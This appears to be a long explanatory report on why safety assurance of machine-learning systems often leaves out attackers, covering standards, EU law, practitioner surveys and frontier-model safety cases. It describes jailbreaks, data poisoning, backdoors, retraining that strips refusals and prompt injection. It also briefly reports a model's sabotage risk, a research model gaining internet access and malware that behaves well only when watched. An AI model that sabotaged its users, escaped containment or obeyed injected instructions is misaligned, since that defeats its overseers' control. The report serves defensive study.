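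The 2025 account reorganises this stage around a log of assumptions about the hardware and environment, with monitors to detect when those assumptions stop being true. Its description of the stage no longer mentions adversarial behaviour. A monitor for unfamiliar images might still flag a strange pattern, but an attacker could design a pattern that evades it.

| AMLAS stage | Adversarial inputs | Data poisoning | Theft |
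|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Only if the system's hazard analysis includes attackers | The same | The same |
| 2. Requirements | Yes, if the team writes a requirement for them | Yes, if the team writes one | Only if the team links theft to unsafe output |
| 3. Data | Testers may add attacked images | Wrong labels, but not poison that looks ordinary | No |
| 4. Training | The team may train on attacks | The log may reveal a doubtful source | No |
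| 5. Verification | Faint changes, or attacks that testers think of | Only if a test happens to contain the trigger | No |
| 6. Deployment | Inputs that look unusual to a monitor | Triggers that look unusual to a monitor | No |

### What AMLAS leaves to others

The last column is easy to defend because AMLAS covers one component, and a method for checking a model can't also cover how a company guards its servers. Hawkins and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should use it without other standards. Nothing in AMLAS prevents a team from treating a printed pattern as one more condition the detector must withstand, with its own requirement, test data and results.

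Whether a system meets its safety requirements can depend on who chooses the test conditions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps per trip in unsafe zones. From random starting positions, it succeeded on 60.8% of trips and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When the testers started it next to an obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so it failed both requirements.

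The small drop in success could be chance, since only 250 trips began from the harder positions, but the time in unsafe zones rose by half. The example has no attacker, but anyone able to put an obstacle beside the vehicle could produce the worse conditions at will. The comparison also uses an average to check a limit that should hold on every trip, so some trips from random positions may have exceeded 20 steps too.

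AMLAS's choice of recommended standards is harder to defend. The 2021 guidance gives five examples: ISO 21448, UL 4600, and one each on aircraft development, the reporting of clinical trials and the safety of autonomous systems. The 2025 account suggests ISO 21448 again, along with another York guide to autonomous systems in complex environments. None of these is primarily a security standard, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. A team that followed only these recommendations could do everything AMLAS requires without writing a threat model.

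Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes it possible to see exactly where attackers drop out of such an argument. Burton starts from a contract between the model $M$ and the rest of the system:

$$\forall i\in I:\quad A(i)\Rightarrow G\big(i,M(i)\big)$$

The contract requires that for every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$, such as "daylight on a rural road", the output satisfies the guarantee $G$, such as "a box surrounds each pedestrian". It applies no matter who chose the input. If a person in a patterned coat walks along a rural road in daylight, the detector still has to draw the box.

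Nobody can prove such a contract for a realistic detector, so Burton replaces it with a condition that engineers can test:

$$P\big(G \mid A\big)\ge AC$$

The probability is an average over the operating profile, and $AC$ is the lowest acceptable success rate. Unlike the contract it replaced, this average does not cover attackers.

This step is unavoidable for accidents in an open environment, and Burton doesn't present it as a way to address security. Burton also notes that a robustness requirement can include adversarial examples. A team could therefore keep the statistical condition for ordinary inputs and add another for adversarial ones.

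### How the standards divide the work

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers to consider malevolent or unauthorised actions when they look for hazards. If such an action is reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends but does not require a threat analysis, followed by a vulnerability analysis to derive security requirements. It leaves the security measures themselves to other documents.

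The car industry has separate standards for safety and security. According to Burton, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, while ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector whose training data included nobody pushing a bicycle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to components that use AI. ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard from 2021, covers attackers.

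The link between safety and cybersecurity is mostly organisational. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity team lists the car's assets, works out what damage an attack on each could cause, and rates the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. It also rates how feasible the attack is. One accepted way is to consider the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. This resembles Littlewood and colleagues' proposal to measure security by effort.

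This arrangement works well for the hacked brakes. The wireless unit is an asset, the crash is damage to safety, and the safety team can tell the cybersecurity team how severe the crash would be. The file of weights on the car's computer is also an asset, since a thief might want it.

The patterned coat is hard to classify as either a security problem or a safety problem. Its wearer doesn't break into any system, and the camera, software and network all work as designed. A cybersecurity engineer could reasonably call the result a weakness in perception and pass it to the safety team, while a safety engineer working to ISO 21448 could just as reasonably call it an attack and pass it back. Communication between the teams solves this only if someone raises the problem and one team accepts responsibility for it.

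UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It requires developers to address security in that case but leaves the details of the security work to other standards. An assessor can therefore object if the case omits security.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework treats safety and security separately, and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction under security. A company that uses the whole framework will come across these attacks. But if a company assigns safety and security to different departments, its safety evaluation may leave out attacks and its security evaluation may leave out injuries. US regulators once found a similar problem with medical devices.

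Separate standards for safety and security make sense because few people are expert in both braking distances and stolen passwords, and a single standard for everything would be enormous. The division works less well for problems like the coat, where the attack is deliberate but the remedy may be better training data or a radar.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is unusually specific about attacks on machine learning. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. It requires these systems to be resilient to errors and faults and, in a separate paragraph, to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.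 The article doesn't name model theft, but attacks on confidentiality could include it.

The article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it does not specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. The provider therefore has to choose a threat model, and a regulator may later disagree with that choice. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify the details.

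Delays in that work helped to postpone Article 15. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the requirements would apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply in December 2026.

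Even then, it will not apply directly to either example system in its ordinary form. EU authorities approve cars under separate rules, and the Act only obliges the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing future rules for cars. For now, the main security law for the pedestrian detector's maker is UN Regulation 155, which requires a certified cybersecurity management system and an assessment of the risks to each vehicle type. A general assistant becomes high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the listed purposes.

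The model behind the assistant probably falls under Article 55 instead, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The law therefore requires them to guard the weights, which AMLAS never mentions.

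Providers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter treats the two subjects together. Companies that sign it promise safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and further training. They must also state a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. Each company sets the rest of that goal according to what its model can do, so two signatories may prepare for different attackers. The code exempts a model from the security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. RAND similarly argues that a company gains nothing by guarding copies of a public model.

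OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Providers that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

A third European document covers AI systems from design to disposal. It began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which builds on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan for a code, and between 83% and 90% supported each of its principles. People who respond to a government consultation on AI security are probably more likely than most to favour it. Sotiropoulos writes in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the government intended the code as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

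ETSI published that specification in 2025 and has since turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles, which include analysing threats specific to AI, protecting data and models as assets, checking suppliers, documenting where data came from and monitoring how the system behaves in use. Together they address all three attacks. However, they are a baseline, and an assessor who checks whether a developer follows them learns more about the developer's practices than about how long a particular model would withstand a skilled attacker.

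California's SB 53, a narrower law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff. The law does not prescribe a level of protection.

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Due in December 2027 and August 2028, on the dates provisionally agreed in May 2026 |
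| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that signed it | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Companies that adopt it | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers | Covers all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024 |
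| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |

### Counting words in the Llama 2 report

Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language models as a quick measure of how much attention frontier developers pay to security. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. All five uses of "security" were general and unrelated to attacks on AI. They take this as a sign that reports on large language models treat security as marginal.

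Word counts are weak evidence for this. "Safety" appears in the names of Meta's training steps, data sets and scores, so the report repeats it whenever it discusses one of them. Writers can also discuss attacks without using the word "security". Meta had more than 350 people, including cybersecurity experts, try to provoke harmful answers, and measured how many successful prompts each person wrote per hour. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the figure for one of its smaller models fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which raised the time per success from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. Although the report calls this work safety, the figure measures attackers' effort, which is the kind of measure Littlewood and colleagues wanted.

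Qi and colleagues still have a point about what Meta did not test. People wrote those prompts by hand, but within weeks of the release, other researchers published an automated search that got Llama 2 to comply with many harmful requests. Meta also published the weights, so anyone could retrain the model. Lermen and colleagues did this and removed its refusals for less than $200. A threat model would have listed automated search and retraining, but the hourly figure doesn't cover either of them.

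The count also comes from only one report, which is more than three years old. OpenAI now trains models against automated prompt injections and publishes the results, so a 2026 report would probably contain much more about attacks, whatever term it used for them.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models have begun to write their own safety cases. How thoroughly a safety case must address attackers depends on its main claim. A developer might claim that the model is incapable of some harmful task, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. If testers have found everything the model can do, a jailbreak won't make it capable of the task, and someone who steals the model gains little unless further training would make it capable. Alternatively, the developer might claim that the model is capable of the task but that refusals and filters prevent it. That claim means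 little unless the developer specifies who will try to bypass these safeguards and how much effort they will make.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes an imaginary developer that hires testers to defeat its safeguards, records the effort they need, and uses the result to estimate how many people seeking to misuse the model would give up. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its protections for Claude Opus 4 takes a similar approach to a real model. It concentrates on people who want help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many harmful questions.

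In other cases the adversary is different. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model itself might work against the people who use it. Even a convincing assessment would provide little evidence about whether a criminal could jailbreak the model or a spy could copy it, and Anthropic deals with those risks elsewhere. A reader who saw only the sabotage report could easily think its finding of "very low risk" covers more than sabotage.

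OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the statement that followed its pause in training. The statement describes them as evidence-based arguments for safety, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. That description does not require a safety case to name any attackers. The statement does take one kind of attacker seriously, the model itself. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs, which is close to an adaptive attack by the model. Whether the cases are equally specific about jailbreakers, thieves and poisoned data will depend on what the reviewers demand.

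Templates could help make such cases comparable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable ones, with standard types of claim, argument and evidence. It lists prompt injection among the unexpected behaviours that emerge only when testers imitate real use. Developers do find out about prompt injection this way, but the description makes an attack sound like a quirk of the model. A safety case that records only the behaviour might state how often the assistant obeyed hidden instructions in tests, but omit who would plant them and how many attempts an attacker could make.

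Lee and colleagues also point out that many organisations build on a model that somebody else owns and may change without notice. Traditional safety cases assume that the system does not change after assessors approve it. A hospital's safety case for an assistant for patients could therefore cite thorough jailbreak tests that were all run on a version of the model its supplier has since replaced.

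## Why safety assurance leaves security out

Many teams assessing the safety of machine learning systems never consider attackers, although the methods and standards they follow would usually allow it. Researchers blame the vocabulary, the way organisations divide up the work, the habits of certification, and practitioners' doubts that anyone will attack them. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and most of the surveys date from 2023 or earlier.

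### Leaving attackers out by definition

Qi and colleagues describe how a disagreement over terms could lead to a gap in the law. Academics might call for regulation of "AI safety" and assume the term includes security. Officials who are used to treating the two separately might then write rules that cover accidents but not attackers, without anyone noticing the omission.

At least one funder has deliberately excluded attackers from a safety research programme. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, issued a call for research proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Its idea of safety included robustness, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes, but it excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". A team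 could therefore apply for money to help a pedestrian detector cope with fog, but not with a coat printed to fool it. NSF later announced a $10.9 million investment in the programme.

Excluding security from a safety programme does not necessarily mean neglecting it, because funders can support it through a separate programme. DARPA was already supporting research on defences, and NSF itself has funded a project on building models that withstand adversaries. The division mainly hurts research that spans safety and security, such as a study of whether training a detector to resist printed patterns makes it perform worse in fog.

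### Medical devices as a test

US medical devices offer a rough test of whether a general duty to manage safety risks makes companies consider attackers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required manufacturers to analyse the risks of their designs. In 2014 it told them in separate guidance to consider cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement. Qi and colleagues conclude that manufacturers' risk assessments left security out until somebody named it explicitly.

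The 2022 law applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and must give the FDA a list of the software components.

Qi and colleagues' reading is plausible, but it isn't the only one. More devices were connecting to networks during these years, which made attacks more likely and might have drawn some of the new attention anyway. The eight years between the guidance and the law also suggest that vocabulary was only part of the problem. The guidance was not binding, so a manufacturer that fully understood it could still decide that the work wasn't worth the cost.

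The FDA has since become more specific. In its cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, the agency treats security risk management as a separate process from safety risk management. It asks manufacturers to rate how easily somebody could exploit a weakness, instead of estimating a probability from past failures. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats. Under that draft, the FDA would expect the maker of a model that reads scans to consider whether its training images represent all its patients and whether somebody could have tampered with the images.

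### Three professions

StJohn-Green writes in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, a paper for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference, that safety and security teams in many organisations share no management below the board. By the time a disagreement reaches the board, it is much too late to change the details of a design.

Security and safety engineers can have real disagreements. Security engineers may want to encrypt the commands sent to a control system, while safety engineers see encryption as one more function that could fail and block an emergency command. The two groups also ask for different evidence. Security engineers consider what a hostile person might do, including things a safety engineer would consider irrational, but they can't supply the probabilities that safety engineers need for their calculations.

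Machine learning adds a third group, the people who build the models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). 82% said they knew about machine learning and 34.5% about security, but only 17.3% knew about both and about attacks on machine learning.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and found that many confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. A practitioner might bring up adversarial inputs and cryptographic keys in the same sentence. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said performance was on their company's AI checklist, and six said security was.

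These start-ups all had fewer than 200 employees, so separate departments can't be the whole explanation. Training may matter more. In the survey of 139 practitioners, people who knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them and reported more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues caution that concern may also lead people to learn about attacks.

### Certificates and moving targets

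Safety analysis of an industrial control system usually assumes that the system changes little over time, that its components fail randomly and independently, and that the people who work with it are honest. As StJohn-Green points out, an attacker can violate every one of these assumptions. Safety engineers can use records of past failures when they draw fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. The security equivalent, an attack tree, includes only the attacks that the people drawing it thought of, so an assessor who has to sign off a finished document may prefer to leave it out.

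Fixing a security weakness can also invalidate the safety evidence. StJohn-Green describes a company that wants to connect a certified system to a network and asks for a protective layer around it so that the system itself doesn't have to change. This seldom works, because no barrier is perfect. The system must also be able to detect an intruder and recover, and adding those abilities changes what the assessor approved.

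Trained models make this problem worse. If SMIRK's developers retrained their detector to resist a newly discovered pattern, any of the detector's weights might change, so they would have to repeat all their tests before they could again claim the miss rate in SMIRK's safety case. A company with a limited budget might therefore prefer not to look for such patterns.

Regulators can reduce this burden by approving plans for changes in advance. The 2022 US law that covers medical device cybersecurity also lets the FDA approve a plan for future modifications along with the device, so a manufacturer can retrain a model within agreed limits without applying again. Safety evidence also goes out of date as roads, clothes and patients change. Attackers make security evidence expire sooner, but a team that accepts an accident analysis based on what was known on a given date could accept a threat analysis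 on the same terms.

### What practitioners told researchers

Many practitioners have not expected an attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 were not securing their models. One security analyst thought attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried mainly about deceptive emails and malware.

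Others expected their suppliers to handle security. Ten of the organisations bought machine learning as a service and 16 used standard toolkits. Many security analysts assumed that the large companies behind these toolkits had already tested them against attacks. That assumption may be fair for ordinary software bugs, but a toolkit's maker can't check whether a customer's training data has been poisoned.

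The sample is biased in two ways. Kumar and colleagues spoke mostly to organisations in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, which we would expect to pay more attention to security than others, so the typical company in 2020 was probably doing even less. They also spoke to nobody who made cars or drones. None of the organisations named physical attacks, such as printed patterns, as its main worry, but a carmaker might have.

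Two years later, Grosse and colleagues found similar doubts. About half of their 139 respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, while 17% thought it likely. Twenty-four said that someone had already circumvented one of their systems, but only five described something the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In another case, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

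Respondents who thought an attack irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not reach their data or that the attack made no sense for their product. Some doubted that anyone would attempt one. Six respondents considered adversarial inputs important but saw them as an ordinary technical failure rather than a security problem, which gives some support to the explanation based on vocabulary. Nine people declined to take part, saying that they knew too little about the subject or that it did not concern them, so the survey may overstate how much practitioners worry.

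Lack of knowledge is the usual explanation for missing defences. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find out what other barriers they faced. Employers gave them little encouragement or training, they had trouble judging how much risk they faced, and their companies put other goals first. If these barriers are typical, a course on adversarial inputs would help only in companies that also give people time to use what they learn.

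These studies describe the period before companies commonly let assistants read email and make purchases, and attention to security has probably grown since then. In the World Economic Forum's annual cybersecurity survey, the share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. But these processes may not cover data poisoning, and many of the organisations buy their AI tools rather than build them.

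### When doubt is reasonable

Practitioners who doubt that anyone could attack them are sometimes right. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and about 76% said the same of their model. Only 4.1% let outsiders both access the model and submit inputs, which the most powerful adversarial attacks require. About 35% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private.

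Academic research often assumes more generous access. This is how published poisoning and backdoor attacks compare with practice:

| Training data the attacker can alter | Published attacks that assume this | Practitioners in this position |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | At most 30% |
| 10% to 30% | 33 | At most 11% |
| Less than 10% | 13 | 20% |
| None | 0 | 30% |

The last column is based on the share of training data that practitioners took from public sources. This exaggerates an attacker's reach because nobody can edit every public source. About a fifth of respondents did not answer the question.

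The mismatch is a fair criticism of the research but provides limited reassurance. An attack that needs only 1% of the data also works against a company that takes half its data from the web. Souly and colleagues later planted backdoors with 250 documents, a far smaller share than any in the table. Nearly half of the practitioners also fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, which may contain backdoors however carefully the company guards its own data. Grosse and colleagues themselves conclude that all six attacks they examined are possible in practice.

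Even a possible attack may not justify the cost of a defence. Suppose an attack has probability $p$ in a given year and would cost the company $L$, and a defence costing $C$ a year would prevent a share $r$ of such attacks. The defence pays for itself when

$$p\,r\,L > C$$

If a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million to an attack, and a defence works half the time, it should spend no more than $10,000 a year on that defence. This could justify a podcast recommendation business spending very little on security.

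The calculation is less reassuring when other people bear the harm, because $L$ includes only the company's own losses. If the same attack would also do $20 million of damage to outsiders, the defence is worth $110,000 a year to the company and outsiders combined. The company still has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000, unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the outsiders' losses. A pedestrian detector can harm outsiders on that scale, though a podcast recommender rarely does.

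### Liability and secrecy

US courts have not settled when a developer must pay for harm that follows an attack. Qi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who finds it unclear what reasonable care would mean for the security of AI in operation. A developer can argue that the industry has no agreed way to stop jailbreaks, so a successful jailbreak does not show carelessness. This weakens the incentive to improve security, though a company with no safeguards could still be liable.

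European product liability law is about to become stricter. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive that covers software. Courts will be able to consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a defect and a hacker together cause damage, the hacker's role will not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

Secrecy creates another difficulty, because assurance depends on other people being able to check the argument. Engineers learn from published accident investigations, but security engineers often keep a flaw secret until the supplier has repaired it, because attackers also read published reports. Qi and colleagues note that in past efforts to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons, US officials often found it easier to share safety technology with other countries than security technology, which could have exposed weaknesses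 in American systems. Bieringer and colleagues met similar caution when two large multinational companies refused interviews after internal risk assessments.

Ordinary software has a partial solution, which is for researchers to report a flaw privately and publish the details after the supplier releases a fix. Kumar and colleagues proposed bringing other software security practices to machine learning, including a shared catalogue of attacks and a way to score how serious each weakness is. Microsoft and MITRE, an American research organisation, published such a catalogue later in 2020.

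Delayed publication works less well for a model because repairing it may take months of retraining and only partly succeed. Developers have good reason to keep some details of their threat analysis from the public, but they can show it to an assessor in confidence. The need for secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why outsiders see so little of this work than for why a team would skip it.

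### Whether AI developers have redefined safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They say developers have taken over the terms of safety engineering and changed their meaning, weakening both safety and security.

Khlaaf and Myers West use the safety case as an example. Traditionally, legislators and regulators first decide how much risk society will accept, and the safety case is then the argument that a system stays within that limit. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for instance, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the limit rather than to show that the system stays within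 it. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined a catastrophe or stated an acceptable probability.

Red-teaming is another example. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful outputs from a model. This can reveal weaknesses in the model, but it doesn't test the organisation around it.

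Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military use. They fear that officials will approve a model because the familiar terms lead them to think it has passed the familiar tests. The armed forces would then depend on a commercial model whose training data and suppliers they do not control, which gives attackers more ways in. They also think the new meaning makes safety easier to dismiss. Safety engineering helps make power plants reliable, but US Vice President JD Vance, whom they quote, said the future of AI would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

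The complaint about borrowed terms is fair, because a reader who knows safety cases from nuclear power or railways could easily expect too much of an AI developer's version. The claim that borrowing them has already weakened security is harder to establish. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the Pentagon for testing what models can do in general instead of what a particular military task requires, but they don't identify a system that failed because officials misunderstood a redefined term.

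The newer usage of "safety" is in one respect an improvement, because it takes attackers into account. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, whereas a frontier developer's safety case about misuse starts by assuming that someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that such a case concerns what the model might help a criminal do, and covers little of what happens when an enemy poisons the data behind a military targeting system.

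### The dispute between safety and security specialists

Attention to security can also crowd out safety. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. A model that fails in a power grid or water system could do great damage without an attacker. After the UK renamed its institute, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) raised a related concern that a narrower approach might leave out ethical problems such as bias. In June 2025 the US government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

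It is no longer accurate to say that frontier developers neglect security. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and Anthropic invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. The surveys of practitioners better describe the far larger number of companies that adapt or buy models.

More attention has not made the two fields agree. In October, Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that the two communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

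Some on the security side complain about access to politicians. In September, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton briefed US senators on the dangers of AI, alongside the researchers Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that the meeting included nobody from cybersecurity, digital forensics or incident response. Hinton had recently said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable". Lee replied that people who believed such numbers would be cashing in their retirement savings, and that nobody is. Retirement savings are a poor test of belief, because someone who accepts Hinton's figure still has a 90% chance of needing the money.

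Lee argues more practically that the debate should return to the work that needs doing now. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly claims that fear of extinction distracts security professionals from the threats they already face. Security professionals and safety researchers do often have different jobs. A hospital's security team has to prevent ransomware and leaks of patient records, not study whether a future model might escape human control.

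Safety and security assurance overlap more in their methods than in their priorities. When OpenAI paused training because a research model had gained limited internet access, it faced the familiar security problem of restricting what an untrusted program can reach. Security engineers also have experience with programs that behave well only when observed, such as malware that checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment before doing anything harmful.

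## How to bring attackers into an assurance case

In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed purpose-built malware, later named Triton, on its safety controllers. These controllers shut the plant down if it enters a dangerous state. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the controllers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally.

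Bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. They shut the plant down, and the people who investigated the shutdown found the malware. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) attributes the detection to a check that compares the controller's three redundant channels. A safety feature therefore exposed the attack, but only because the attackers had made a mistake. The US government blames a Russian state research institute for the attack and has charged one of its employees, though the charges remain allegations.

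Suppose the plant's ordinary controls let the process get out of hand once in ten years, and its safety controllers fail to respond one time in a thousand. If these failures are independent, the plant can expect one accident in 10,000 years. With the safety controllers disabled, it can expect one in ten years, even if the attackers do nothing else. StJohn-Green and Wetherill think attackers would put this much effort into a safety system only for a larger purpose, such as causing a major accident.

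### Security-informed safety, claim by claim

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term security-informed safety for safety assurance that counts deliberate attack among the causes of hazards. They check each part of an existing safety case to see whether the possibility of attack requires them to change the claim, extend the argument or treat the evidence differently. The hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise their estimates of how likely each one is to lead to an accident.

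Their example is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or medical infusion pump. Its top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service properly and safely. Safety cases often leave assumptions about the surroundings unstated, so the first change is to add a threat model and state any outside protection the device relies on. In a 2017 paper on smart devices, Bloomfield and colleagues grade attackers from A to E. Level A includes unskilled people who run attack programs written by others. Level E is an expert who can build new tools, rehearse on a large test bed, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders.

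The next change adds confidentiality to the case. The device must not leak information that makes a successful attack much more likely, and it must protect any information that is valuable in itself. A detector's weights are both kinds of information. The revised case also includes the claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. This matters for an assistant with access to email, because an attacker who hijacks it could use it to send harmful instructions to other people's assistants.

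The original case already includes the claim that the device will cope with future events, such as failed components. The revised version adds malicious events, including kinds of attack that do not exist yet. Protections also weaken with age. The 2017 paper gives the example of cryptographic hash functions, which become less secure as people find ways to break them. A manufacturer might therefore have to replace equipment that still works.

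The claims about configuration and training keep their wording but need more support. A second person might have to check the settings, for example, and users might need to learn how an attacker could approach them. Bloomfield and colleagues select suitable measures from a NIST catalogue, such as dividing duties between people and giving each user only the access the job requires.

Suppliers present a harder problem. An evaluator examines one example of the device, and the assurance case then includes the claim that the supply chain delivers equivalent ones. This can be difficult to establish even when everyone is honest, because small changes to digital equipment can matter. For the pedestrian detector, engineers can use a hash to check that the weights file in the car is the one they tested. A hospital that uses an assistant over the internet can't check this itself, because the supplier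 holds the weights.

Finally, Bloomfield and colleagues question whether the evidence itself can be trusted. Safety standards already call for engineers to justify their trust in software tools, but an attacker might make a tool insert hidden code or omit findings from its reports. In machine learning, someone could alter the program that scores the tests so that it skips images containing a trigger. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recording which organisation is responsible for each claim and piece of evidence, so that an assessor can see where one dishonest company could undermine several parts of the case.

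This method is good at finding questions that a safety case has missed, but it doesn't settle how much security is enough. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues expected this to be hard to demonstrate for security. Seven years later, the *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) from the IET, a British engineering institution, found no published guidance on how to demonstrate it for cyber attacks.

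### A golf cart with an object detector

The TIGARS project tried part of this approach on a real vehicle. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a converted Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private land. The cart used stereo cameras, a laser scanner (lidar) and YOLO, a neural network that recognises people, vehicles and other objects.

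The TIGARS team used an established method, the hazard and operability study (Hazop). Engineers take each flow of data in a design and apply a list of guidewords, such as "no action", to ask how it could go wrong. They then record possible causes, the resulting hazard and anything that would reduce the risk. The team kept the standard guidewords but added malicious acts to the possible causes. A full security-informed Hazop would also add security guidewords and include experts in both safety and security.

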